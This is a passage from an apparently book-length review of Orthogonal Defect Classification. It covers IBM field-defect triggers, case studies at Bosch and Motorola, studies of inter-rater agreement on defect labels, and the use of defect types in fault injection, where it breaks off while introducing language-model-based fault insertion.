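The example also ignores time. Chillarege and Bassin studied 2,770 faults that customers reported during the two years after release of an operating system with several million lines of code. They read each report and assigned a trigger, and found that different triggers peaked at different times:

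- Startup and restart faults, documentation faults and backward-compatibility faults appeared soon after release.
- Lateral-compatibility faults did not peak until almost a year later, probably because customers had begun to install other products that did not exist when the testers did their work.
- Workload and hardware-configuration faults appeared mainly in the second year, which suggests that customers took that long to push the system to its limits and upgrade their machines.

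A comparison with early customers could therefore miss the hardware problem in the uneven test. If those customers used the booking system for three months on the same servers as before, they would report few hardware defects, and the field distribution would look reassuring.

Only 720 of the 2,770 faults, or 26%, had system-test triggers. Chillarege and Bassin conclude that about three quarters of the faults had escaped from review, inspection or function test, although many people had hoped that only the last stage, system test, let faults through. This result depends partly on how escapes are defined. If a customer enters an unusual value and the program crashes, the trigger is variation and the fault counts as an escape from function test, even though the system testers missed it too. This definition still helps teams decide where to add a test. But analysts should compare defects found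 in system test only with field defects that have system-test triggers, because most of the others would make the distributions differ even if system test had worked as intended.

### Field defects in MVS, DB2 and IMS

Classifying defects by trigger changed the advice on how to find a class of serious defects in MVS, IBM's mainframe operating system. These defects corrupted main storage, the computer's memory. Sullivan and Chillarege classified the ones that customers had reported, and the 1992 paper by Chillarege and colleagues reports that the most common trigger was boundary conditions, which arise at the limits of what a program expects, such as a list that is completely full. Timing triggered only 12.4% of the defects. Many people had believed it was the main trigger, which made testing on a variety of hardware, where operations would run at different speeds, the obvious way to find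 them. Chillarege and colleagues concluded that inspecting the low-level code for boundary conditions would find many more of these defects than hardware tests would, at the same cost or less.

However, the 12.4% is a share of the defects that reached customers. If IBM's testers were already running MVS on many kinds of hardware, they would have removed many timing-triggered defects before release, and the share might rise if they stopped those tests. The figure therefore supports adding inspections more than cutting hardware tests. The 1992 paper does not report how many defects inspectors found by following the advice.

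For DB2 and IMS, the same paper compares triggers as well as defect types, using about three years of customer reports from the field. Most of the DB2 defects surfaced under stress or heavy workload, while the IMS defects were spread much more evenly over several triggers. Chillarege and colleagues suggest that DB2, the younger product, was running in more new environments, while IMS had a more stable set of workloads. A test manager with extra time could reasonably spend it on load tests for DB2, but would have no equally obvious choice for IMS. The comparison also depends on how customers used the products, since if DB2's customers ran it closer to its limits, they would report more stress defects even if IMS contained just as many.

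### What an empty category can show

Review triggers also provide information about the reviewers' experience, because some triggers require more of it than others. A newcomer to a product can find faults by working through the details of a design document. Checking backward compatibility requires experience with the product, and checking lateral compatibility requires knowledge of other products as well.

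In one IBM pilot, reviewers examined the design of a product that interacted heavily with other products. They found no interface defects through the lateral compatibility trigger. Chillarege and colleagues reasoned that either the developers had done excellent work or the review was deficient. They looked at the reviewers' skills and the defects found, and concluded that the team lacked experience across products. The project then held a second review and assessed it with the same triggers, but the paper does not report its findings.

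A short calculation shows why the reviewers' skills mattered. Suppose a design contains N defects of a certain kind and the reviewers have a probability d of finding each one, independently of the others. The probability that they find none is

(1 − d)^N

If d is 0.5, the category would be empty only about 3% of the time for a design with five such defects, so a zero would be good evidence that the design had fewer than five. If d is 0, the category is always empty whatever the value of N, so a zero provides no information about the design.

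The reviewers' lack of experience suggested that d was close to 0 for lateral compatibility. This was a good reason to hold another review, but it did not show that the design was faulty. Excellent developers can have their work checked by a weak review team, so both explanations could have been true. Only reviewers with the right experience could find out whether the design was faulty, by looking for the missing defects.

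Chance can also leave a category empty. At the storage division, Messmore had project teams write down the share of defects they expected from each trigger. One plan assigned lateral compatibility 5% of the defects in high-level design review. If the reviewers found 20 defects, they would have a 36% chance of finding none with this trigger (0.95 to the power of 20), even if the plan were right. With 60 defects, the chance would fall to about 5%. A team should therefore be cautious about interpreting a zero when it has found few defects. When it has found many, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the team still has to check whether its reviewers could have seen the problem.

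### Decisions in four IBM projects

A project team has to explain an unusual count before it can act on it. Bhandari's *Attribute Focusing*, presented at a 1993 workshop, describes a method for this. A program searches the classified defects for unusual figures and puts them into short tables, which the project team spends one or two hours trying to explain. The program ranks a single value by the difference between its observed share and the share it would have if all values were equally common. It ranks a pair of values by the difference between how often they occur together and how often they would if they were independent.

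In one project, function defects made up 33% of the defects found in inspections of the low-level design. They would have made up 13% if all eight defect types had been equally common. (The figures in Bhandari's examples are approximate because the exact data were proprietary.) The team realised that it had misunderstood what customers wanted. Part of the required functionality had become clear only after high-level design, so designers were creating it when they should have been working out details. The team reworked the requirements document before continuing.

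The 13% is a poor forecast because eight defect types are unlikely to be equally common. Its only purpose is to help the team notice a large number. The team then has to decide whether that number indicates a problem, and here it could check the explanation against the design documents and the original requirements, without using the defect counts.

In another example, staff on a major operating system answered a questionnaire about every defect found in the field. On 66% of the forms, they chose test cases as the best way to find similar defects, and on 32% they chose little use of the function as the reason the defect had stayed hidden. If the answers were independent, both would appear on 21% of the forms, but they appeared together on 27%. The team inferred that its test developers were poor at judging how much of the product's functionality their tests covered, so writing more tests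 in the same way would not help. A six-point difference is weak evidence for such a specific conclusion. Bhandari adds that project teams became dramatically better at assessing coverage when they used a new tool, but gives no figures.

Bhandari lists four projects, with between 104 and 2,602 defect records each. All four teams said they understood their work better after the meeting, and all four took action. Bhandari counts only insights that the teams had not already reached with their usual methods of analysing defects. Bhandari and colleagues published a fuller account of such cases in the *IBM Systems Journal* in 1994. The 1993 summary reports the teams' opinions and actions as outcomes, but does not compare the number of defects that reached customers with the number that would have reached them otherwise.

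### A slow test and its explanation

*Test and Development Process Retrospective* (Chillarege and Prasad, 2002) used triggers to find out why testing of a business web application had taken longer than expected. The testers found around 1,000 defects in 200 days. Discovery was slow for the first 40 days, sped up until day 100 and then slowed again. In the first stage, about 70% of the defects were serious enough to stop testing until a programmer fixed them.

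More than half of the defects had the coverage trigger, meaning they surfaced when a tester used one function in an obvious way. Most of the others had the variation trigger. Chillarege and Prasad argue that these basic failures blocked the testers, much as start-up errors can hide later faults. Code inspection or unit testing could have caught many of these defects, so they concluded that the test team was not solely responsible for the delay and that the development stages had contributed to it. The product also had about one defect per function point (a unit of program functionality), twice the industry average they cite.

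The share of coverage defects fell from one stage to the next while the share of variation defects rose. Chillarege and Prasad considered this the most compelling evidence that the product was stabilising, because a growth curve during function test also depends on when developers deliver new code. But the trigger distribution depends on the order of the tests. If testers try simple cases first and unusual values later, the coverage share will tend to fall even if the developers fix nothing. A record of how many tests of each kind the testers ran, and how many failed, would help to distinguish a stabilising product from an effect of test order.

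Chillarege and Prasad also interpret two low counts in opposite ways. They found few defects with logic or design-conformance triggers and called this a very positive sign that the team's design reviews had worked. But they found none with workload or stress triggers and warned that such defects might reach customers. The warning is the safer inference, because function tests rarely push a system to its limits. The praise for the design is less secure because complex tests are generally better than simple ones at testing the underlying design, as Chillarege and Bassin point out, and this project found few defects through complex tests. The team may have missed some design defects because it didn't run the tests that would have exposed them.

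The retrospective recommended better inspection and unit testing, and suggested that the next release might need only half as much time in test. The study did not follow the next release to check this projection.

### Spacecraft in operation

In 2004, Lutz and Mikulski of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory reported using an adapted form of ODC to classify nearly 200 safety-critical anomalies that had occurred on seven spacecraft during operations. They found unexpected patterns, including the roles of rare events, degraded hardware and difficulties in accessing or delivering data. Many anomalies exposed software requirements that nobody had identified. Engineers responded to some anomalies by changing documentation or operating procedures.

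These responses make a defect type harder to interpret. On a spacecraft already in flight, engineers may change a procedure because it is quicker or safer than changing the software, so the correction partly reflects what they were able to change. The trigger is less affected, since a degraded sensor is the same condition whichever repair they choose. The study was a pilot that looked back at existing reports, so it could suggest improvements but had no comparison group to measure their effect.

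### Adapting the scheme

Several organisations have had to change ODC before using it. *An Industrial Case Study of Implementing and Validating Defect Classification* (Freimut, Denger and Ketterer, 2005) describes work with the Bosch unit that makes control systems for petrol engines, where about 900 people developed software. The researchers decided that they could not transfer an existing scheme directly, because the ODC defect types mainly suit code and Bosch also needed to classify defects in its function specifications, which differ from ordinary design documents.

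Freimut and colleagues kept the principle of classifying a defect by its correction. They asked a small group of developers what they correct in a specification to fix a defect, turned the answers into a list, and had the participants in a larger workshop check it for gaps and overlaps. The types for specifications included logic, quantification and concept. A separate list for code included computation and control flow.

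Freimut and colleagues also recorded where each defect had been introduced, which ODC's inventors had rejected as guesswork. Developers at Bosch already decided whether a fault lay in the specification or the code as part of their ordinary work, because they sent the two kinds to different people for repair. The researchers proposed concept development as a third source but dropped it after interviews showed that such defects were hard to identify.

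Messmore's storage division made smaller changes. It altered the lists for trigger, impact and source to match local terms, and its coordinators wrote separate examples for programmers who worked close to the hardware. Those programmers called an abnormal program stop a "panic" rather than an "abend", the term used in ordinary IBM software, so some would not have realised that an example about abends applied to them.

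Motorola kept the standard scheme but had trouble getting useful data from it. Saraiya, Lohner and Baik report in *Monitoring and Improving the Quality of ODC Data* that poorly trained engineers misclassified defects, which made the results meaningless. Managers did not see the promised benefits, and engineers saw no action taken on the data, so they became less willing to collect it. By the time anyone questioned the figures for a release, its developers had moved on to the next one and had no reason to correct them.

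As a remedy, Saraiya and colleagues used past defects and the judgement of experienced engineers to rate the probability of each combination of defect type and trigger as low, medium or high. In their data, lateral compatibility had triggered 53% of interface defects but only 9% of checking defects. An engineer who chooses an unlikely combination is prompted to review it while the details are still fresh. They warn engineers not to change a classification just because it is unusual. Otherwise, the new data would come to resemble Motorola's past data, and a new problem that produced an unusual combination would be harder to see. The case study describes how these ratings could improve the data, but it does not measure whether projects that used them delivered better software.

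### Doubts about the evidence

Tailoring helps people apply the classes, but it makes different products harder to compare, and that comparison was one of ODC's original attractions. Comparing DB2 with IMS makes sense only because both products used the same triggers. Bosch could compare one release of an engine controller with the next, but it could not easily compare its "quantification" defects with anything at IBM.

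In *Paper*, a blog post about the 1992 article, Pipitone (2009) doubted that ODC was objective enough to compare projects. Pipitone also thought that linking types to stages in two steps might only split one subjective judgment into smaller ones, and called the account of expected distributions "maddeningly vague". The 1992 article leaves the thresholds for high and low to experience, so an analyst who already suspects the design team could choose a threshold that confirms the suspicion.

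Teams in the storage division partly answered this last objection by setting their expected trigger shares before a stage began. One plan for function test expected 70% of defects to come from tests of single functions, 20% from sequences, 5% from error recovery and none from heavy workload. Such a plan can turn out to be wrong, and the team can spot the missing workload tests before testing starts. However, Messmore also advises teams to update their projections when the project plan changes. This is sensible for planning, but if a team revises a projection after seeing the defects, comparing the two is no longer a test.

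Published reference distributions would be a stronger answer, but few exist. IBM kept much of its data confidential, and Freimut and colleagues could show only selected or illustrative results. Motorola's percentages are public but come from one organisation, and some seem to be based on very few defects. For example, five triggers each account for exactly 20% of Motorola's build defects, which is what five defects would produce. A team elsewhere could use these figures as a rough guide to which combinations are common, but not to decide whether a 15% share in its own data is abnormal.

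Most of the favourable evidence comes from people with a stake in the method. Chillarege and Bhandari helped to develop ODC, and by 2002 Chillarege had his own company, which published the retrospective. Messmore's job at IBM had included persuading programmers to adopt one quality programme after another. The Motorola and Bosch accounts came from outside IBM, and both describe difficulties with the standard scheme, but their authors were also promoting their own remedies.

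None of the pilots and case studies from IBM Research, Chillarege's company, Motorola or Bosch compares projects that used ODC with similar projects that did not. Bhandari and Roth compared feedback with and without Attribute Focusing, but that tests a way of analysing defect data, not the value of classifying defects. The improvements in the four IBM projects could have come partly from the meetings, because a team that discusses its defects for two hours may find a weak requirements process even if the tables it reviews are uninformative. An organisation could test this by introducing ODC to its teams at different times, in random order, and comparing the defects that reach customers.

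The effort ODC requires is easier to estimate. Chillarege and colleagues found that classifying a defect took from under one minute to four minutes, so 1,000 defects would take at most about 67 hours, and some of their training classes lasted three hours. ODC also requires analysts' time and changes to tools, and the storage division had site coordinators who worked on nothing else. For a large project, finding one serious requirements problem early could save enough work to justify all of this. A small project might classify too few defects to distinguish such a problem from chance, but would still need the training and the tools.

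## Whether different people choose the same category

In the industrial projects, one engineer usually chose the label for each defect. If a colleague would have chosen a different label, the distribution of defect types partly depends on who classified them. Several researchers have tested this by having two or more people classify the same defects independently. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from above 0.8 to barely above 0.2.

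### Inspectors who knew the code

The best results come from a German company that was writing a data-mining program of about 30,000 lines. The person who wrote each piece of code inspected it with one other person. Each inspector first read the code alone with a checklist, listed the defects and gave each one a type. The two then met, discarded false alarms and agreed on the type to record for each remaining defect. El Emam and Wieczorek compared the types the inspectors had chosen before the meeting.

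Three inspectors worked in two pairs. Kappa was 0.66 for one pair and 0.82 for the other, which El Emam and Wieczorek rate as good and excellent. Kappa can be calculated only from defects that both inspectors in a pair found, and the inspectors tended to look for different kinds of defect. Both found only 99 of the first pair's 432 defects and 41 of the second pair's 173, so the results leave out more than three quarters of the 605 defects.

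El Emam and Wieczorek used a simulation to estimate how the missing labels would have affected kappa. If an inspector had missed a defect that the meeting recorded as "interface", the program drew a label at random from those the inspector had given to other interface defects. Over 1,000 runs, kappa averaged 0.80 for the first pair and 0.76 for the second, and it almost never fell to 0.6. The simulation assumes that inspectors would classify the defects they missed as consistently as the ones they found, which is doubtful if they missed some because they knew less about that kind of problem.

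The second pair's score also depends on very few defects. About two thirds of their 41 shared defects were documentation defects, and only 14 were of any other type. If both inspectors used the types in roughly those proportions, a kappa of 0.82 means they agreed on about 37 of the 41, and one more disagreement would have lowered kappa by almost 0.05.

The project also changed the standard list of types. It dropped timing/serialization, which did not apply to its program, and algorithm, because a commercial library supplied most of the algorithms. It added several classes, including data, naming conventions and understandability. It also used "function" for errors in logic, loops and computation, many of which would be algorithm defects under the 1992 list. The inspectors therefore never had to decide whether faulty logic needed a formal design change, so the study did not test the judgment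 that separates function from algorithm defects in ODC.

The inspectors had trouble with one of the added classes, "data". Developers said they sometimes could not tell it from "assignment". When El Emam and Wieczorek merged the two classes, the lower kappa rose from 0.66 to 0.73 and the higher one stayed the same. They suggested either merging the classes permanently or defining "data" more clearly. The 1992 list has no data class, so merging would bring the scheme closer to the original.

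The checklist probably also helped, because its questions were grouped by defect type. One question under "assignment", for example, was whether variables were initialized properly. An inspector who found a defect by asking that question already had a label for it.

### Students who saw the correction

In 2004, Henningsson and Wohlin tested whether an independent group could classify faults for a process improvement programme. Eight people, all with at least a master's degree but little experience of defect classification, used an adapted version of ODC to classify 30 faults from a repository. Their agreement was unsatisfactory, and Henningsson and Wohlin concluded that the material they had supplied was not good enough for people to classify faults consistently.

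Falessi and Cantone ran a much larger experiment two years later. Their 112 students had six hours of lectures on defect classification, with at least two worked examples of each type, and then up to three hours to classify the 24 planted defects. Comments in the code showed the correction, as ODC requires. The experiment left out timing/serialization because the students had not yet studied programs that do several things at once.

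On average, 69% of the answers for a defect matched the most common answer for that defect. The table also shows how often two students would disagree about the same defect.

| Type | Answers matching the most common one | Probability that two students disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | 83% | 28% |
| Relationship | 82% | 29% |
| Assignment | 77% | 39% |
| Function | 75% | 34% |
| Interface | 54% | 60% |
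| Algorithm | 48% | 65% |

The figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, because the most common answer may be wrong. Falessi and Cantone planned to ask IBM's experts for reference answers but did not have them for this experiment.

The probability of disagreement allows a rough comparison with kappa, though the 69% is not directly comparable. This probability averaged 43%, so two students chosen at random would agree 57% of the time. If they had guessed evenly among the six types and a blank answer, they would have agreed 14% of the time. Putting these two agreement rates into the kappa formula gives about 0.5, well below the German inspectors' scores.

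Falessi and Cantone's 97% "orthogonality" is only the share of students who gave exactly one answer, so it is compatible with all this disagreement. In the experiment, single answers that differed from the most common one outnumbered blank and double answers by about ten to one. Asking programmers to mark the labels they were unsure about would therefore miss most of a team's questionable labels.

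Students agreed much more often when their lectures had included similar defects. With no similar examples, 54% of answers matched the most common answer. With two or more, 89% did, and the probability that two students would disagree fell from 60% to 17%. Falessi and Cantone infer that experienced professionals should come close to complete agreement. That goes beyond the evidence, because the students may have recognised defects that looked like the ones in the lectures. A programmer on a new product will keep meeting defects that no course has covered, and for those, 54% may be a better estimate of how many answers would match the most common one.

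Falessi and Cantone warn against using the figures for each type to judge how hard it is to classify, because the students had seen more examples of some defects than of others. Algorithm and interface may have scored badly partly for this reason.

Discussing cases can raise agreement quickly. In *A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics* (2019), which used categories other than ODC's, the two raters' kappa rose from near 0 to 0.82 after one training session. However, they had already labelled half of the posts in the second measurement before the session.

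### Which types people confuse

The students' disagreements were concentrated within a few groups of categories. When the most common answer was checking, 95% of answers were checking or algorithm. When it was relationship, 90% were relationship or interface. When it was assignment, algorithm or interface, 90% of answers were one of those three. Henningsson and Wohlin's raters had also confused algorithm with assignment and with checking, so the problem is not limited to one set of students or examples.

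Disagreements follow a similar pattern outside ODC. In *Learning from Past Mistakes*, the author and senior technical managers reviewed the labels of 71 industrial defects. They confirmed 91% of the labels for the kind of failure and 88% of those for its origin. Most corrections moved a defect between neighbouring categories, such as back-end coding and database-related origins.

Confusing algorithm defects with interface defects does little harm, since the 1992 scheme associates both with low-level design. Confusing either with assignment defects is worse, because the team may inspect more code when the design is at fault.

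### Raters with only a message or a report

Rahman and colleagues had 89 raters classify 12,875 changes to infrastructure scripts, with at least two raters for each change. Most raters were graduate students with about two years of professional experience. They received the 1992 paper and other reading, and classified each change from the programmer's short message about it and the summary of any linked issue report. These messages do not include the corrected code and can be as brief as "fix nginx config-package service ordering".

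Kappa was between 0.21 and 0.23 for the scripts of all four organisations. The raters agreed on the label for 42% of the changes. The first author, who was not a rater, decided the other 58%, including many of the labels that support the finding that assignment was the largest class.

Many of the raters' disagreements must have been about whether a change repaired a defect at all. About 75% of the changes ended up as "no defect", and if the raters had agreed on which ones those were, they would have given the same label to at least 75% of all changes. This makes it hard to accept Rahman and colleagues' suggestion that the raters may have agreed on which changes were repairs and disagreed only on the defect type. The low kappa therefore does not show how well the raters could have told the ODC types apart.

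Rahman and colleagues checked the final labels by sending 50 from each organisation to the programmers who had written the messages. The programmers agreed with between 89% and 98% of them, and kappa was 0.8 or 0.9. Rahman and colleagues note that the resolver had industrial experience with such scripts and that the sample may have contained easy cases. The method also makes agreement more likely, because the programmers were shown a label to accept or reject instead of choosing their own. Someone who would have chosen "checking" for a one-line repair might well accept "assignment" when asked.

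Another pair of data sets covers a different ODC attribute, impact, which records how a defect affects the customer. *Two datasets of defect reports labeled by a crowd of annotators* (Hernández-González, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) describes 962 reports from Compendium, a program for mapping ideas and arguments, and 675 from Mozilla, the project behind the Firefox browser. Five people with a background in computer science labelled each set using only the text of the reports, choosing from 13 impacts such as reliability, usability and installability.

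The sample reports in the companion paper, *Learning to classify software defects from crowds* (2017), show how the raters came to disagree. All five put a request for a spelling checker under "requirements", the class for customer expectations that the developers had not known about or had not prioritized. A request for a find-and-replace function also asked for something new, but two of the five put it under "usability". When a report said that an encryption option did not work on the IRIX operating system, two raters chose requirements, two chose maintenance and one chose reliability. Each of these choices is defensible, and the report gives no basis for deciding among them.

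All five raters agreed on 23% of the Compendium reports and 17% of the Mozilla reports. Derek Jones calculated a version of kappa for several raters in his blog post *Classification of code updates* (Shape of Code, 2026). The 95% confidence intervals were 0.26 to 0.29 for Compendium and 0.28 to 0.33 for Mozilla.

The Compendium figure looks too low. Hernández-González and colleagues list how many reports had five, four, three or two matching labels, and these counts imply that at least 52% of all pairs of labels match. Chance agreement is about 21%, so kappa should be at least 0.39. The same calculation for Mozilla gives a range that includes Jones's result. The calculations also fit the observation by Hernández-González and colleagues that agreement was generally lower for Mozilla, whereas Jones's intervals put Compendium slightly lower. Even a kappa of 0.4 would only just reach the level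 that El Emam and Wieczorek consider adequate.

Jones was not surprised by the low agreement, since the raters were probably outsiders and some impacts, such as installability and migration, need knowledge of the product. This explanation fits migration, which one Compendium rater chose 20 times and another 91 times. But installability was one of the easiest impacts to recognise, since users who cannot install a program usually say so. The five raters chose it between 82 and 92 times each, and all five agreed on it for 59 reports.

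### Comparing the studies

| Study | What people classified | Preparation | What they could see | Knowledge of the product | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Emam and Wieczorek | Defect type, adapted list | Checklist grouped by type | Code, before correction | One of each pair had written the code | Kappa 0.66 and 0.82 |
| Henningsson and Wohlin | Faults, adapted version of ODC | Little experience of classification | Material on 30 faults from a repository | Independent group | Unsatisfactory |
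| Falessi and Cantone | Six defect types | Six hours of lectures | Short pieces of code with the correction | Hardly needed | 69% matched the most common answer; roughly 0.5 on a scale like kappa's |
| Rahman and colleagues | Eight defect types, "other" and "no defect" | Reading material | Message about the change and issue summary | Mostly outsiders | Kappa 0.21 to 0.23 |
| Hernández-González and colleagues | Impact | Descriptions of the categories | Text of the report | Probably outsiders | Kappa about 0.3 for Mozilla; 0.26 to 0.29, or about 0.4, for Compendium |

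Agreement was highest among people who knew the code and lowest among people who had only read a short text about it, probably because a message such as "minor fixes" gives a rater little information. But the studies differ in too many ways to show how much each condition contributed. The German inspectors knew the product and had a helpful checklist, many easy documentation defects and no algorithm class. Any of these could explain part of why they agreed more than the students did.

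The inspectors agreed closely even though they classified defects before anyone had corrected them, while the students saw every correction and often disagreed. This weakens the 1992 argument that a programmer who knows the repair will have little trouble choosing its type. However, the students were novices, and seeing the correction may help experienced programmers more.

None of the five studies tests ODC quite as its inventors meant it to be used, with the programmer who corrected a defect classifying it immediately afterwards. Such a test is difficult because measuring agreement takes two classifiers, and only one person has just made the correction. A team could come close by having the colleague who reviews each correction also classify the defect, without seeing the programmer's choice. Both would know the product and the change, and the second classification would add a few minutes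 of work per defect.

The low scores for impact are weak evidence about defect types, because impact depends on the customer's situation and not on the repair. None of the five studies tested triggers, although many of the industrial conclusions depend on them.

### How wrong labels change a distribution

Classification mistakes cancel out over a large number of defects only if as many defects wrongly enter each class as wrongly leave it. In an invented example, the hotel booking system has 200 defects of three types. Programmers mistake 10% of function defects for algorithm defects and 10% of algorithm defects for function defects. They also mistake 20% of algorithm defects for assignment defects and 20% of assignment defects for algorithm defects.

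| True type | Recorded as function | Recorded as algorithm | Recorded as assignment | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function | 18 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| Algorithm | 12 | 84 | 24 | 120 |
| Assignment | 0 | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Recorded total | 30 | 98 | 72 | 200 |

The errors do not cancel, even though the error rates are the same in both directions, because 10% of a large class is more than 10% of a small one. The function class loses two defects and gains 12. Its share rises from 10% to 15%, and an analyst who expected 10% might order an unnecessary design review. The algorithm share falls from 60% to 49%. The function count would have been correct if the two classes had been the same size, or if programmers had misclassified 12 of the 20 function defects. In the second case, most of the defects labelled as function would actually be algorithm defects, which could mislead anyone who examined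 them for a common cause.

Collecting more defects does not correct the recorded function share. With 2,000 defects and the same error rates, it would still be 15%, and the analyst would only be more confident in it.

Comparisons over time are safer if the error rates stay the same. Let s be the true share of function defects, a the proportion of them that programmers record as something else, and b the proportion of other defects that they record as function. Then

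recorded share = s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b = b + (1 − a − b)s

In the example, a is 2/20, or 10%, and b is 12/180, or 6.7%. If the true share rose from 10% to 30% in the next release, the recorded share would rise from 15% to about 32%. The recorded increase would be a little smaller than the true one, but the team would still see it. A moderately unreliable class can therefore reveal a large change, as long as the same people apply it in the same way.

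If the classification error rates change, the recorded share of function defects can change even when the design does not. Suppose new programmers join who never record other kinds of defects as function defects, but still miss 10% of the function defects. The recorded share would fall from 15% to 9%. The same can happen between stages if different groups classify the defects.

Two of the five raters who classified the same 675 Mozilla reports each recorded 130 reliability problems (19%), while another recorded 375 (56%). For Compendium, the number of "capability" problems ranged from 16 to 288, depending on the rater. If one rater had labelled last year's Mozilla reports and another this year's, the project might have appeared to become much less reliable. Two raters with the same total can still disagree about which reports belong in the category.

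Real mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly. In a paper on defect prediction models, Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues think people probably don't mislabel issue reports at random. The students fit this pattern, since they repeatedly confused a few pairs of types.

A team can correct for its error rates by having experts reclassify a random sample of defects, estimating a and b from that sample, and solving the equation for s. With a recorded share of 15%, this gives (0.15 − 0.067) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.067), or 10%, the true share in the example. The method needs experts whose labels the team trusts, and a fresh sample whenever the people or the product change. The sample also has to be reasonably large, because in this example an error of one percentage point in b shifts the result by slightly more than one point.

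### Motorola's harmony matrix

Motorola's "ODC Harmony Matrix" rates combinations of type and trigger, and is meant to catch wrong labels as engineers enter them. Saraiya and colleagues first filled it in from their own experience, then compared it with past defects whose labels a team of experienced engineers had verified. They let those engineers overrule the data for a few combinations.

The matrix comes in two versions because engineers are often sure of either the type or the trigger but not both. One version starts from the type and rates the triggers, and the other does the reverse. For example, 44% of Motorola's timing defects had the concurrency trigger, which is rated high for that type. Only 3% surfaced when someone was following the program's flow. That trigger is rated low, so engineers who choose it for a timing defect should recheck their classification.

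The ratings reflect more than probability. Lateral compatibility, which accounted for 23% of timing defects, has a high rating, while side effects, which accounted for about 20%, have a medium one. Saraiya and colleagues rated them differently to match an existing procedure that leads engineers through the triggers in a fixed order. For algorithm defects, a trigger that accounted for 8% has a high rating, and one that accounted for 24% has a medium rating.

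A low rating is also weak evidence of a mistake. Even in the verified data, about 11% of algorithm defects had triggers with a low rating, so an engineer who classified 100 typical algorithm defects correctly would still have to reconsider about 11 of them. Rechecking them is little extra work if each takes a minute.

The larger weakness is that the matrix cannot detect a wrong label when it forms a likely combination, which is often the case with the most common confusions. Following the program's flow was the trigger for 40% of algorithm defects and 44% of checking defects, and both combinations have a high rating, so an engineer who mistakes one type for the other would see no warning. The same is true of assignment and interface defects that surface through lateral compatibility. The matrix is probably better at catching careless entries and serious misunderstandings than at settling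 the close decisions that divided the students. Clearer definitions and more examples are more likely to help with those decisions.

Saraiya and colleagues also propose that managers count unlikely combinations to see which teams need training and whether a team is improving. This could work as a private check, but it becomes risky if teams know managers are judging them by the count, because the easiest way to lower it is to choose the likely label every time.

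Motorola could have tested the matrix by having experienced engineers classify samples of defects from before and after its introduction, without seeing the original labels. If the matrix worked, the original labels would match theirs more often in the later sample. Agreement among the ordinary engineers would be a poorer test, because two people who follow the same prompt will tend to agree even when the prompt is wrong.

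## Defect types in fault injection, automatic labelling and AI-written code

Researchers also use the ODC defect types where there is no development process to measure. They use them to choose faults to insert into working programs, to train software that labels bug reports, and to compare human-written code with code written by language models. This work doesn't use the associations between defect types and development stages, so the types have to be useful as descriptions of mistakes alone.

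### Choosing faults to insert

In fault injection, engineers put a fault into a program to see how the rest of the system responds. They might delete the date check from the hotel booking system to find out whether the payment module rejects a stay of minus two nights or charges for it. The result is informative only if the inserted faults resemble the ones that reach users. Christmansson and Chillarege (1996) therefore used faults found in one release of a large IBM operating system to decide what to inject. According to *ProFIPy* (2020), which describes a later injection tool, they proposed injecting each ODC type in the same proportion as it occurred among those faults.

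Engineers can use a distribution over types to decide how many faults of each type to insert, but an instruction like "insert an algorithm fault" is too general for a program to carry out. Durães and Madeira (2006), in *Emulation of Software Faults*, studied real faults from the field to find more precise instructions. A later summary by Duraes, Fonseca and colleagues, in *Field Studies on Resilience*, covers 668 faults in 12 open-source programs, including the Vim text editor and the Linux kernel. The researchers read the corrections developers had published after release and gave each fault an ODC type. They left out timing/serialization because the data contained nothing about it. The function type was the hardest to assign because the projects kept no record of design decisions, so the researchers had to judge from the code whether a repair had needed a design change.

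They also recorded whether something was missing, wrong or extraneous. The table compares their distribution with the earlier IBM one, which they recalculated without timing faults.

| Type | Faults | Share | Share in the IBM study | Missing | Wrong | Extraneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | 143 | 21% | 22% | 62 | 70 | 11 |
| Checking | 167 | 25% | 17% | 113 | 53 | 1 |
| Interface | 49 | 7% | 8% | 11 | 38 | 0 |
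| Algorithm | 268 | 40% | 43% | 222 | 40 | 6 |
| Function | 41 | 6% | 9% | 21 | 20 | 0 |

Duraes and colleagues conclude that the distribution of fault types is reasonably independent of the kind of program. The totals support this better than the individual programs do, and Vim heavily influences those totals because it supplied 249 of the 668 faults. In ScummVM, which runs old adventure games, 57% of the 74 faults were algorithm faults and 8% were checking faults. In Joe, another text editor, 15% of the 78 faults were algorithm faults and 45% were checking faults. The researchers treat Joe as the one exception, but anyone injecting faults into a program like it would do better to use that program's own fault history than the average distribution.

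A universal distribution of fault types would make fault injection easier, but it would also be a problem for ODC, which can measure a process only if the mix of defects changes with the process. All 668 faults were found after release, so the mix could still change during development even if it is similar across released programs. However, the more similar it is after release, the less the mix of field defects can show about how any one team worked.

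### From types to operators

To make the faults reproducible, the researchers divided each ODC type into patterns by programming construct. Within the algorithm type, the two most common patterns were a missing "if" together with the statements it controls (80 faults) and a missing function call (71 faults). Together they account for 56% of the algorithm faults.

Each pattern can become an operator, a rule for finding a suitable place in a program and changing the code there. For a missing function call, the tool finds a call that the program could run without and deletes it. A small difference in what the tool removes can change the defect type. Removing only the condition, so that the booking system always applies a discount, inserts a checking fault, while removing the discount calculation as well inserts an algorithm fault.

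The resulting technique, G-SWFIT, has 13 fault types, which according to *ProFIPy* cover 60% of the faults in the sample. The other 40% include many that no small edit could imitate. For example, the correction for 21 of the function faults was to write new program modules. A system that survives these injected faults therefore tolerates common small mistakes, but it may still fail badly when part of the design is missing.

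The list of patterns has since grown to 61. *PyResBugs* (2025), a collection of real bugs that escaped testing in Python projects, contains examples of 56 of them, and the other five depend on ways of programming in C. The most common pattern is a missing parameter in a function call, at 10.8%. In the earlier field study, faults with a missing or incomplete parameter made up only 1.6%. One likely reason is that a C compiler usually rejects a call with too few parameters, while Python functions often have optional parameters, which a programmer can omit by mistake without a warning. A distribution taken from C programs would therefore be a poor guide to injecting faults into Python.

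### Language models that insert faults

A fixed list of operators can insert only faults that somebody has described in advance, whereas a language model trained on real bugs can write a fault to suit a particular function. De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo compared the two approaches on OpenStack, a system for running cloud services, in *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026). They trained two models, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, on pairs of correct and faulty functions from *PyResBugs*, and used the ProFIPy tool for the rule-based faults. They gave the models the code but not the ODC labels.

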